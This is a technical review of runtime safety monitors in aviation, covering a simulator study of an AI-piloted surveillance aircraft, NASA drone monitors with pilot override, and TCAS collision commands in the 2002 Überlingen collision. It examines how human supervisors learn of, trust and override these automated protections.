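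3. It measures whether the prediction lies closer to the nearest unsafe example or to the nearest safe one.
4. It converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value, shows this to the pilot, and gives an alert if the number reaches a threshold.

The threshold is the miss rate the user will accept. If it is 0.05, the monitor should fail to give timely warning in at most 5% of the runs that become unsafe. With N unsafe examples, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee without alerting all the time is 1/(N + 1). The 50 examples in the study allow a guarantee of about 2%, and guaranteeing one miss in a thousand would take 999. Unsafe examples are easy to produce in simulation.

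Feldman and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a manoeuvre called a rudder doublet, in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They built the monitor from ten sets of examples and tested it on 500 runs, and its miss rate stayed below the chosen level. A simpler monitor that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the known limit gave fewer false alarms. The more general method is therefore mainly useful when engineers can't write the limit as a formula, for instance because it depends on a slow structural analysis.

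The guarantee covers only missed warnings, so a monitor could satisfy it and still raise many false alarms. It also assumes that the real aircraft falls within the range of estimates used in the simulation. A test flight may take place because nobody is sure of that, and if the aircraft falls outside the range, the stated miss rate no longer applies.

The p-value would also be easy to misread. A value of 0.3 means that about 30% of the unsafe examples looked no more dangerous than the current situation a quarter of a second before they broke the limit. A pilot may take it for a 30% chance of breaking the limit, but that chance depends on how often the manoeuvre breaks the limit overall, which the p-value doesn't include. A plain instruction to abort would serve the pilot better, with the p-value left to the engineers.

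Timing is a more serious problem. Feldman and colleagues set the alert a quarter of a second before the violation and say this leaves the pilot time to act. The research behind Auto GCAS put the time needed to react to a ground warning and begin a proper recovery at two seconds or more. Releasing the rudder is simpler, and a test pilot would be ready for it, but a quarter of a second is roughly how long a person takes to respond to any signal. The designers could make the alert earlier, but the prediction would be less accurate and the extra time would not help much in this manoeuvre. The whole doublet lasts two seconds, so an alert two seconds ahead would have to come before the pilot had touched the rudder. The computer would have to perform the abort itself, or the pilot would have to start with a smaller rudder input and use the monitor's result to decide whether to try a larger one.

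## Simulator and flight studies of people supervising aircraft flown by software

The F-16 tests recorded the aircraft's behavior in detail, but they recorded much less about what the pilots understood at each moment. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied people's understanding in a simulator, with participants who mostly could not fly an aircraft. A Canadian company and NASA have flown real aircraft under software control. They took fewer measurements of the people involved, but their flights included real takeovers and overrides.

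### An analyst aboard an aircraft with no pilot

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues simulated a military aircraft that carries an intelligence analyst but no pilot. Each participant sat in a mock cabin with a projected view of the sea off San Diego. They had to classify the ships in an area quickly while keeping the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons. The "AI pilot" was a fairly simple program that followed a search pattern. Thirty people completed the study, and the researchers analysed the results of 27, of whom 22 had no flying experience and one had a pilot's licence.

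Participants had a mouse and a map on a 20-inch screen. They could click on the map to choose a new destination, but the result depended on which of four behaviours the software was using.

| Behaviour | What the software did | What a click did |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flew a fixed search pattern | Sent the aircraft to the chosen point |
| Collaborative | Flew a fixed search pattern | Made a request that the software could refuse |
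| Collision Avoidance | Flew the pattern but steered around enemy weapon zones | Sent the aircraft to the chosen point by a route around the zones |
| Search Optimization | Suggested a better pattern on request, for the participant to accept or reject | Sent the aircraft to the chosen point |

Everyone flew each behaviour twice, once with 10 ships moving at 5 knots and once with 20 ships at 15 knots. The researchers varied the order to limit the effects of practice and fatigue.

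Only Collision Avoidance used runtime assurance. A planning algorithm found a route around the weapon zones, and a safety filter corrected any command that would still take the aircraft into one. The filter was of the optimising kind described in the runtime assurance tutorial. For each ship it tracked the margin

h = ‖x − z‖² − D²,

where x is the aircraft's position, z is the ship's position and D is the radius of its weapon zone. A trail of green dots on the map showed the planned detour. Participants could change the destination, but they could not steer the aircraft directly or switch the filter off, so they had neither takeover nor monitor override in the full sense.

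### What the filter changed

The comparison between Waypoint and Collision Avoidance appears mainly in a companion paper, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews for Intelligence, Surveillance*. The table combines results from that paper and the main study.

| Measure | With the filter |
|---|---|
| Damage, 10 ships | Negligible, as it was without the filter |
| Damage, 20 ships | Much lower, except when the filter failed |
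| Mission time | Longer |
| Correct answers about the situation, 10 ships | No change |
| Correct answers about the situation, 20 ships | 44.4%, against 70.3% without it |
| Time spent looking at the control station | No significant change |
| Mental demand, time pressure and effort | No significant difference among the four behaviours |

The filter made missions as much as 20% longer, according to a follow-up by Jimenez Cortes, Coogan and colleagues. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because a detour takes longer than a straight line. Participants also complained that the aircraft made wide, sluggish turns.

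The filter did not clearly reduce workload, which is a little surprising because it relieved participants of a whole task. They rated their workload after each run on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100. Doubling the number of ships and speeding them up raised mental demand by 9.9 points and frustration by 13.1, so the questionnaire could detect a harder run. Collision Avoidance had the lowest average mental demand of the four behaviours, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Heart rate variability, the physical measure of workload, showed no clear relationship with the number of ships or the software's behaviour.

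Frustration did depend on the behaviour and was highest in Collaborative, where the software sometimes refused a request. Participants saw an alert that the software was unable to comply, but were not told why. In interviews, they said the missing explanation was what frustrated them most. "Request refused" is therefore a poor status signal for a supervisor unless it comes with a reason, such as "enemy ship on route". Participants nevertheless rated their own performance highest in Collaborative. The paper had predicted the opposite, yet it reports that its results support the prediction.

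#### Situation awareness

The study's most worrying result is the fall in correct answers from 70.3% without the filter to 44.4% with it, or from 19 to 12 of the 27 participants. Agbeyibor and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the software, or that classifying 20 ships left them too busy to monitor it.

Another possible explanation is that the questions differed in difficulty. Participants answered one question after each run. The published example for the busy Waypoint run was how many red targets appeared, and the example for the busy Collision Avoidance run was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. If the second question was harder, the filter may have had little or no effect on awareness. Asking both groups the same set of questions would have settled this.

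None of the example questions is about the filter, either. A participant might know exactly when the software was making a detour and still not know which quarter of the map was emptiest. The study tested awareness of the ships but not mode awareness, which matters more for deciding when to intervene.

Approving the software's suggestions may have helped. In the busy runs, participants answered best in Search Optimization, where they had to judge each proposed pattern before accepting it.

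#### Trust

The researchers gave the trust questionnaire only once, after all eight runs, so its results don't distinguish trust in the filter from trust in the other behaviours. The evidence on the filter comes from interviews, in which participants said they liked being able to leave navigation to the software while they classified ships, and that the protection made them trust it more. Most would still not have trusted it in real life to navigate precisely near enemy ships.

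Participants who experienced a filter failure said they trusted the software less afterwards. Agbeyibor and colleagues see this as a useful correction, and it probably was, but it came too late to prevent the damage.

### A filter that failed without warning

In some of the busy runs, the filter could not find a command that kept the aircraft out of every weapon zone. This can happen when zones overlap or when ships close in from several sides. The aircraft then kept flying towards an enemy ship and entered its zone. The software gave no warning, and participants who did not choose another route took damage.

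The Have Leash analysis had recommended an alert in this situation, and the Georgia Tech simulator shows the consequences of leaving it out. The alert would have been easy to add, because an optimisation program normally reports when it fails to find a solution.

The researchers attribute five unusually high damage scores in the busy Collision Avoidance runs, nearly a fifth of the runs, to filter failures. The published plot includes these five but leaves out five more extreme scores.

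The claim that the filter made results more predictable is based on the interquartile range of run scores, which covers the middle half of the runs. Each score weighted damage and mission time equally. In the busy condition, the range fell from 0.163 without the filter to 0.057 with it. Typical runs became more predictable, but the failures that most needed a human response had little or no effect on the range, because the worst quarter of runs can get much worse without changing it.

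Participants looked at the control station just as much with the filter as without it, so attention alone was not enough to notice a failure. They had to work out from the map that the aircraft was no longer avoiding a zone, while also classifying ships. Two participants who were new to AI read intentions into the software's movements and took some of the movements as suggestions. Someone who thinks this way might mistake a failure for a deliberate manoeuvre and not intervene.

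### Experiments on telling the supervisor more

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether a better display would have helped, and none appears to have kept the safety monitor the same while varying only what its supervisor was told about it.

*PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, a summary of his doctoral thesis, describes two later Georgia Tech experiments that come close. In one, on surveillance with several AI agents, more transparency about the agents improved performance and teamwork. In the other, a filter that adapted its safety margins to the operator's attention improved safety without making missions less efficient. Such a filter helps inattentive operators without requiring them to pay attention. Because its margins change, a supervisor would need to see the current setting, as with the adjustable filter in Have Leash.

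The most detailed recent experiment tested automation that takes over routine tasks, and it did not include a safety monitor. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), 24 Army aviators did four desktop tasks at once: tracking a target, watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. When the predicted workload was too high, the software either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the software's thresholds.

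The researchers also froze the simulation and asked questions. "Comprehension" in the table includes knowing which tasks had been automated, which is close to mode awareness. "Anticipation" means predicting what would happen next.

| Average result | Software takes over, no panel | Software takes over, panel | Aviator decides, no panel | Aviator decides, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
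| Anticipation (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced comprehension and anticipation, and they recommend hiding the panel by default. Their averages support only the finding on comprehension. Anticipation and multitasking were better with the panel, and the aviators' workload ratings hardly changed. The conclusion is based on composite scores from a statistical method that does not fix whether a high score means more or less of what is being measured, so a reversed sign might explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is a weak reason to hide information from a supervisor.

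The finding about who decides on the handover is more convincing because it agrees with the averages. Aviators understood the situation better when they made the handover themselves than when the software imposed it. They also spent less time watching tasks they no longer had to do. With the panel on, for example, they spent 14% of their viewing time on the fuel task when they had chosen to automate it, against 33% when the software had imposed the automation. Part of the gain in comprehension may come simply from remembering which switch they pressed. A safety monitor that acts in the last second leaves no time for this choice, so its message has to make up for the supervisor's lost involvement.

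Studies of robots offer some further evidence. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) found that high-level indicators of the situation reduced people's workload and shortened their reaction times when they switched a robot's level of autonomy. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compared types of assistance for people operating a robot remotely. Some participants preferred no assistance because it was predictable, while others preferred assistance that consistently respected the safety limits. Participants felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended.

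*Safety-Critical Bilateral Teleoperation for Omnidirectional Aerial Manipulation Using Force-Sensorless Haptic Feedback* (2026) describes a flying robot whose operator can feel the safety filter's corrections through the hand controller. This feedback could suit a filter like Guardrails, whose gradual corrections are easy to miss. The robot was less stable when the researchers tested it without the part of the filter that keeps its motors within their limits. Removing that part also removed the feedback about its corrections, so the test doesn't show how much the feedback itself helped.

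The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. Participants could fly the busy Georgia Tech scenario with the same filter and planned failures. One group would get no message, another would get a message at the moment of failure, and a third would see a display of the shrinking margin beforehand. The researchers could then compare how soon each group chose a new route.

### Safety pilots in a two-seat aeroplane

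*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests in which, unlike in a simulator, a pilot's own safety could be at stake. Between 2021 and 2023, the Toronto company Ribbit tested software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land a small two-seat aeroplane. A safety pilot on board could monitor the aircraft's state and disengage the software to fly by hand. On other flights, a remote pilot supervised from a ground station.

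Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data from their own tests. They estimated how much they had trusted the software, from 0 to 1, and how much trust each phase had required. In the researchers' model, the pilot takes over when trust falls below the required level.

| Phase | Trust required | What the safety pilot did |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | Sometimes took over because the software drove too gently |
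| Take-off and initial climb | High | Kept a hand over the disengage switch |
| Cruise | Lower | Let the software fly, with trust rising slowly |
| Landing | Highest | Kept a hand ready to take control |

The taxi takeovers show that not every takeover is a sign of danger or distrust. The pilots thought the software was safe enough on the ground but were impatient with it. Engineers watching the same taxi run saw the software performing as designed. Takeover logs would be much more useful if pilots could record their reasons.

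In cruise, the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, and the crew's trust rose as they saw this repeatedly. But some tests measured the aircraft's response to a series of increasingly rapid control movements, and in these the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they made them by hand, even though they knew the software could control them more finely. The researchers attribute this partly to the sense of control. A display of the coming movements and their limits might have helped, because a supervising pilot doesn't know what comes next the way a pilot who is flying does.

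The review covers normal flights, so it has little on trust after a serious surprise. In the nearest example, the software changed from its take-off controls to its climb controls just after lift-off. A sudden nose-down movement at that point raised the pilot's stress and reduced trust, even if it was safe. The pilot had only moments to decide whether it was a normal transition or the start of a dive. A short message announcing the change of controls would let the pilot tell the difference if it arrived before the movement.

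The trust curves come from a handful of people who reconstructed their own feelings after the event. They based their estimates partly on disengagements and body language, so the curves can't independently explain why a pilot disengaged the software. The paper doesn't give the number of takeovers, and five of its seven authors worked for Ribbit. The pilot's hand over the switch is better evidence than the curves because the cockpit camera recorded it at the time. Filming the hand may also be an inexpensive way to measure a safety pilot's concern without interrupting them.

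### When the pilot is the backup controller

In Ribbit's flights, the pilot decided when to take over, but in a NASA experiment with small drones, a safety monitor handed control to the pilot whenever it detected a problem. In *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016) wanted an inexpensive way to make autopilots acceptable in small private aircraft. A certified monitor would watch an uncertified autopilot, and the human pilot would be the backup controller.

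The researchers deliberately fed the autopilot unreliable position data. If the position jumped too far from one reading to the next, the monitor switched control to the pilot. This happened several times per flight and became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was controlling the drone. Hook and colleagues report similar confusion in Auto GCAS tests, where some pilots thought they had flown a recovery that the system had started slightly before they did.

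The team also tried delaying the alert that told the pilot about the switch, and afterwards called for prompt and aggressive alerts. The autopilot has already lost control when this switch occurs, so a delay meant to filter out brief, harmless switches could leave the pilot unaware of the need to fly.

### NASA's independent monitor

In NASA's later drone tests, the monitor had its own responses and did not always have to rely on a pilot. In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues describe 115 flights of an eight-rotor drone at NASA's Langley Research Center. A separate computer monitored the commercial autopilot and selected an action when it detected a hazard. On the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, it only recorded its selections. On the next 54, which ended in October 2023, it could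 send them to the autopilot.

| Hazard | Default action |
|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately |
| Battery has less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Drone would fall outside the permitted area if it lost power | Land immediately |
| Pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Loss of control could injure people below | Land immediately or fly to the landing point, depending on the risk |
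| Obstacle comes within 50 feet | Hover and let the pilot take control |

If several hazards occurred together, landing immediately took priority, followed by flying to the landing point and then hovering. Before any action, another program checked whether the autopilot could carry it out. Flying to the landing point, for example, required working navigation and valid coordinates. The response was latched, meaning the drone could resume its planned route only with the pilot's permission, signalled by the throttle setting.

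The pilot also had a switch that controlled a relay between the monitor's computer and the autopilot. With the relay closed, the monitor could command the autopilot. The pilot could open the relay to cut the monitor off, a clear example of monitor override, and then fly by hand or let the autopilot continue by itself.

#### What happened when the pilot used the switch

Flight 97 shows why the supervisor needs information before switching a monitor back on. The monitor had just sent the drone towards its landing point because of the risk to a virtual crowd below. The pilot opened the relay, which blocked the monitor's commands, then made the drone hover briefly and returned it to its route. For the next half minute, the drone flew over a denser crowd and between two virtual buildings while the monitor recommended an immediate landing once a second. When the pilot closed the relay, the drone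 began to descend at once.

This was a success in a test, where the pilot regained control within seconds, but it would be an unpleasant surprise in ordinary service. A display beside the switch could show the waiting command, such as "Monitor will land now", so that the pilot could move the drone first. Have Leash called for a similar check before its collision filter went back on.

On flight 115, the monitor detected a low battery and recommended landing immediately. The pilot opened the relay and made the drone hover while the ground station operator confirmed the reading. The pilot then flew back by hand and landed near the launch point. This was a sensible use of monitor override because the permitted area was a triangle with sides of about 600 metres. Even at 5 metres per second, the drone could cross it in two minutes, well within a reserve of 200 seconds. A pilot needs to know the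 remaining flight time to make this judgement, since a "battery low" message alone could mean three minutes or ten seconds.

Ancel and colleagues say that the monitor's commands took effect almost immediately in nearly all cases. However, the buildings and crowds were virtual, and the researchers set a constant high wind in the software to raise the estimated risk. They did not measure the pilot's workload or trust. The design had no backup controller independent of the autopilot, so if the autopilot failed, the aircraft might not carry out the monitor's command to land. The researchers say that a full system would need a separate trusted controller.

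### What a data link adds

Unlike a pilot on board, a remote supervisor depends on radio for both status information and commands, and either can fail while the other still works. The NASA drone used one link for the pilot's controls and another to send telemetry, the aircraft's status data, to the ground station.

The telemetry signal weakened briefly on flight 115. Following its own rule for a weak signal, the autopilot turned the drone towards the landing point before the NASA monitor reacted to a nearby virtual building. After a few seconds, the pilot opened the relay and told the drone to hover. The ground station operator reported the weak signal, and they waited about a minute for it to recover.

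Both the autopilot and the NASA monitor could send the drone to the landing point, so the pilot could not tell from its movement which had done so. Opening the relay blocks the monitor's commands but does not affect the autopilot's own rules. The status message should therefore name the source of a manoeuvre as well as its reason. In this case, the pilot still had a working control link, and a colleague at the ground station could explain the manoeuvre.

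#### Delayed status

A delayed link gives the supervisor an accurate account of the past. Suppose the drone sends its status every P seconds, each message takes L seconds to cross the link in either direction, and the supervisor takes t seconds to respond. At speed v, the drone can travel up to

v(P + 2L + t)

between an event and the arrival of the supervisor's command. The following figures are illustrative, with a speed of 20 m/s and a response time of 2 seconds.

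| Time between messages | Delay each way | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Negligible | 40 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.1 s | 54 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 80 m |
| 2 s | 1 s | 120 m |

Delay also makes overriding the monitor risky. Suppose the monitor begins to brake and the message reaches the supervisor half a second later. The supervisor takes two seconds to decide that the braking is unnecessary, and the cancel command takes another half second to arrive. If the monitor has already finished braking, a command to switch it off would remove protection against the next hazard. One remedy is to number each intervention and include that number in the cancel command, so that the aircraft can ignore a command to cancel an intervention that has ended.

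#### Lost status and the default action

A screen may keep showing "monitor active" long after the link has failed, because no new message has arrived to change it. The ground station should therefore show the age of the latest message and mark the status as unknown when that message is too old. The last known status is still worth showing, as long as the supervisor can see that it is old.

The aircraft needs a default action for the same situation, because it can't wait indefinitely for instructions. Knowing the default in advance also gives the supervisor some of the missing status information. If the rule is to fly to a set landing point, the supervisor can predict where the aircraft is going, warn people there and keep others out of the way. This works only if the aircraft follows the same rule every time or the supervisor knows the exceptions.

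NASA's rules contain such exceptions. A drone that loses its pilot's link flies to the landing point, but if satellite navigation also fails, it lands where it is. If an obstacle is near when the link fails, flying to the landing point takes priority over hovering. This is partly reasonable because hovering is meant to give a pilot time to take over, which the pilot can't do without a link. But the check before the manoeuvre covers only navigation, speed data and landing coordinates, not whether a building is in the way. A default action for a lost link needs its own collision protection because nobody can correct the drone's route.

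Designers must also decide how long the drone should wait after losing the signal before it acts. If it acts at once, every weak signal interrupts the flight. Waiting ten seconds would avoid many interruptions, but at 20 m/s the drone would cover 200 metres without supervision. The safest delay depends on what lies ahead. Over an empty field, the drone could slow down and wait for the signal, while near a boundary it should act sooner.

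Another NASA project avoids making safety depend on the link to the ground station. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes a drone that has several safety monitors and began flight tests in May 2017. The paper's diagram labels the link "non-safety critical". When the monitors disagree, the software gives priority to the hazard with the worst consequence. Hitting another aircraft could kill people, so it takes priority over hitting the ground, which for an uncrewed aircraft is mainly a loss of property.

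This arrangement limits the authority a designer can safely give the remote supervisor. The supervisor may choose a new route or call the aircraft back, but no protection can depend on their approval, because the request might never reach them. A veto avoids this problem. Skoog also lists light, sound and voice systems among the aircraft's outputs, and these could warn people nearby even when the supervisor's link is down.

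## TCAS: collision avoidance commands that the air traffic controller could not see

Since the 1990s, large airliners have carried a collision monitor called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Their pilots also take instructions from a second supervisor, the air traffic controller on the ground, who keeps aircraft apart by assigning altitudes and headings. TCAS is a backup for when that separation fails. In 2002, TCAS sent its commands only to the cockpit, and a controller who did not know about them repeated an order that contradicted one.

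### From a warning to a coordinated command

TCAS needs no ground equipment. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It also works out how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is closing, and every second it recalculates the time left until the closest point of approach. The thresholds below apply above 20,000 feet and come from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the Überlingen collision.

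| Time to closest approach | What the pilots see and hear | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 48 s | A yellow symbol and "Traffic, traffic" | Look for the other aircraft, but not manoeuvre |
| 35 s | A red symbol and "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Respond within 5 s and reach 1,500 feet per minute |
| Later, if the danger persists | "Increase climb" or "Increase descent" | Respond within 2.5 s and reach 2,500 feet per minute |
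| After the danger has passed | "Clear of conflict" | Return to the assigned altitude |

The message at 48 seconds is a traffic advisory. The one at 35 seconds is a resolution advisory (RA), which is effectively a command. Red and green arcs on the vertical speed indicator show the pilot which rates of climb or descent to avoid and which to fly.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The vertical separation this produces depends heavily on both crews complying. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude 36 seconds before they would meet. By a rough calculation, a crew that waits five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of a g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute will move about 740 feet up or down in that time.

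| Crew told to climb | Crew told to descend | Vertical gap when they meet |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | About 1,470 ft |
| Stays level | Descends | About 740 ft |
| Descends | Descends | Almost none |

A crew that ignores its command halves the gap, and a crew that does the opposite removes it.

TCAS predicts a collision and selects the recovery, as Auto GCAS does on the F-16, but it relies on the pilot to fly the recovery. The command therefore has to come early enough for the pilot to react. Relying on the pilot also makes TCAS very easy to override. An F-16 pilot has to press a switch or push hard on the stick to cancel a recovery, but an airline pilot can override a TCAS command by doing nothing or by obeying someone else.

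### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance, on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. By the time he noticed the conflict and ordered the Tupolev to descend 1,000 feet, it could no longer do so in time to keep the required separation.

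| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 43 | | | Begins ordering the Tupolev to descend, in a message lasting almost 8 s |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot responds within about 2 s | Finishes the message |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb command, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
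| 29 | The crew acknowledges the order | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent | |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the aircraft keeps descending | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

TCAS had not yet issued a command when the controller began his first order, so the order did not contradict it at that point. His second order did contradict TCAS, and it ended the Tupolev crew's discussion of which instruction to follow. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

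He had little chance of discovering his mistake. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until eight seconds before the collision. When he saw the Tupolev descend, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another workstation to deal with an Airbus that was coming in to land. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and his colleague was resting, as was customary on night shifts. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. Controllers in Karlsruhe had seen the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, where the main telephone system was out of service.

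The Boeing crew followed TCAS correctly, but the command to descend faster reduced the gap because the Tupolev was descending too. The Boeing pilots received no alert that the other crew was disobeying its TCAS command. They had to infer this from a small traffic display or by listening to the controller's radio messages while carrying out an emergency manoeuvre.

TCAS could reverse its commands if one crew did not comply, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended within 100 feet of each other, so no reversal came. Simulations for the BFU showed that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the commands and separated the aircraft safely if the Boeing crew had obeyed. In 2004, European specialists' concerns about this weakness led to a proposed change, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) helped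 evaluate. According to the FAA's guide to TCAS, the next software version, 7.1, improved reversals for aircraft that chase each other vertically. TCAS still works only if at least one crew obeys.

### Why the command outranks the controller

In 2002, the rules for pilots were inconsistent about whether to obey TCAS or the air traffic controller. The BFU collected these rules, including those of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

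| Document | Instruction |
|---|---|
| ICAO flight procedures | Pilots keep their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a backup to air traffic control, but crews must follow its command over a contrary clearance |
| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and obeying the controller are the most important protections, but manoeuvring against a TCAS command is prohibited |
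| European training leaflet | If TCAS and the controller conflict, the pilot should follow TCAS |
| ICAO rules for controllers | Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the flight path |

The Tupolev captain's flight manual could be read as supporting his decision, but it also prohibited the maneuver that followed from it. His crew had learned about TCAS in a classroom and a parked aircraft, never in a simulator. The investigators listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late action, the crew's descent and the staffing of the night shift.

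The rule is now much clearer. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Bramble, 2026) reports that the FAA's guidance is for crews to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions. ICAO now takes the same position, according to *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots.

The BFU's main argument for this order of authority is that TCAS issues a command only after the controller's separation has failed or is about to. Checking with the controller at that point uses up time the crew needs for the manoeuvre. TCAS also coordinates the command with the other aircraft, which the controller cannot see. TCAS updates its calculation every second, whereas the Zurich radar updated every 12 seconds. For the next half-minute, TCAS has better information about these two aircraft than the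 controller, who may still understand the wider traffic situation better.

FAA guidance from 2001 let a crew disregard a TCAS command if following it would endanger the flight, or if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could keep clear. The Tupolev manual gave ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS commands. German guidance said that a crew that decided not to follow a command must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

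The exception for a crew that can see the other aircraft is the most doubtful. The Tupolev's commander reported seeing the Boeing 56 seconds before the collision. The air was clear, but in the dark neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye. The investigators accepted that pilots should in principle make the final decision, but pointed out that pilots have no better basis for that decision than TCAS can provide.

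Under the rule, once the pilot reports the manoeuvre, the controller should give information about traffic but no contrary instructions. The controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected as soon as it leaves its clearance to follow a command, and resumes responsibility after the crew reports returning to its clearance or receives a new one. The rule's weak point is its reliance on the pilot's report. At Überlingen the report came 23 seconds after the command, partly because the radio channel was busy, and the controller missed it. The Tupolev crew had no TCAS manoeuvre to report, because they were following the controller's instructions.

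### Sending the command to the controller's screen

An obvious remedy is to send the command to the controller automatically, which engineers call RA downlink. The equipment on both aircraft had provision for this, but nobody had activated it.

The idea is older than the accident. *26 years of RA Downlink. The world moved on. Have we?*, a presentation covering developments up to 2016, traces it to French and American studies in the early 1990s. These studies found it potentially useful but technically unrealistic, and left open who would be responsible for the aircraft. Japan began technical trials after a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 nearly collided near Yaizu, injuring 100 people. Controllers' opinions were split.

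The Überlingen collision revived European interest in RA downlink, which would show controllers the commands TCAS gives to pilots. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, assessed whether this was feasible and useful in its *Review Of ACAS RA Downlink* (2003). That November, 30 controllers from ten centres tried it in a two-week experiment, and most saw clear benefits, according to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). Kaminski-Morrow reported from a later workshop that the main purpose of the downlink was to stop controllers from unknowingly contradicting TCAS.

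A controller's approval is weaker evidence than a measured reduction in contradictory orders, and later trials did not provide that measurement. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller working* (2014) describes simulations at Langen, Germany, which showed that displaying TCAS commands to controllers was feasible but did not settle the best procedure, the design of the display or how much it would improve safety. The simulator could not reproduce realistic TCAS commands, so the researchers collected no quantitative results.

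The strongest argument for a downlink is that it does not depend on a busy pilot finding a gap on the radio. The main argument against it is delay. *RA Downlink*, an article on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, warns that a command may be out of date when it appears, for instance because TCAS has just reversed it. In rare cases, a controller could also see a command the pilot does not have. The article adds that everything on a radar screen is subject to delay.

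The Überlingen timings show how little time a controller can have to act on downlinked TCAS commands. The Zurich radar picture updated 20 seconds before the collision, so the previous update would have come about 32 seconds before it. If that earlier update had included the commands, the controller would have had about three seconds to notice them before he repeated his order. If it had come a few seconds later, he would have contradicted TCAS anyway. Even a late message would have given him a reason he otherwise lacked to look at the two aircraft again.

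His correct response at that point is less clear. The rule barred him from interfering with an aircraft that was following TCAS, but the Tupolev was following his order instead. Withdrawing that order would have been sensible, and a downlink procedure needs to include that step explicitly. The display would also have to show the TCAS command beside the aircraft's actual climb or descent. If he had seen only "climb", he could have thought the aircraft was climbing when it was descending.

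Use of the downlink today is uneven. According to an undated EUROCONTROL workshop report, the Überlingen collision gave some organisations further reason to introduce it, newer radar can carry the messages, and commercial control systems can display them. There appears to be no worldwide requirement to use the downlink, and controllers without the display still depend on pilots to report the commands by radio.

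### Commands withheld near the ground

TCAS is also designed to withhold messages at low heights, because a command to descend near the ground could cause an accident and dense traffic around an airport would cause many nuisance activations. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, gives the nominal height limits.

| Height above ground | What TCAS withholds |
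|---|---|
| Below 1,450 ft | Commands to increase a descent |
| Below 1,100 ft | Commands to descend |
| Below 1,000 ft | All commands |
| Below 500 ft | Spoken traffic warnings as well |

The last two thresholds are 100 feet lower for a descending aircraft and 100 feet higher for a climbing one. An aircraft coming in to land therefore gets no commands below 900 feet and no spoken warnings below 400 feet, though the word "TRAFFIC" still appears on the display.

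Designers chose these height thresholds partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger commands in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of those false alarms, but nobody lowered the thresholds.

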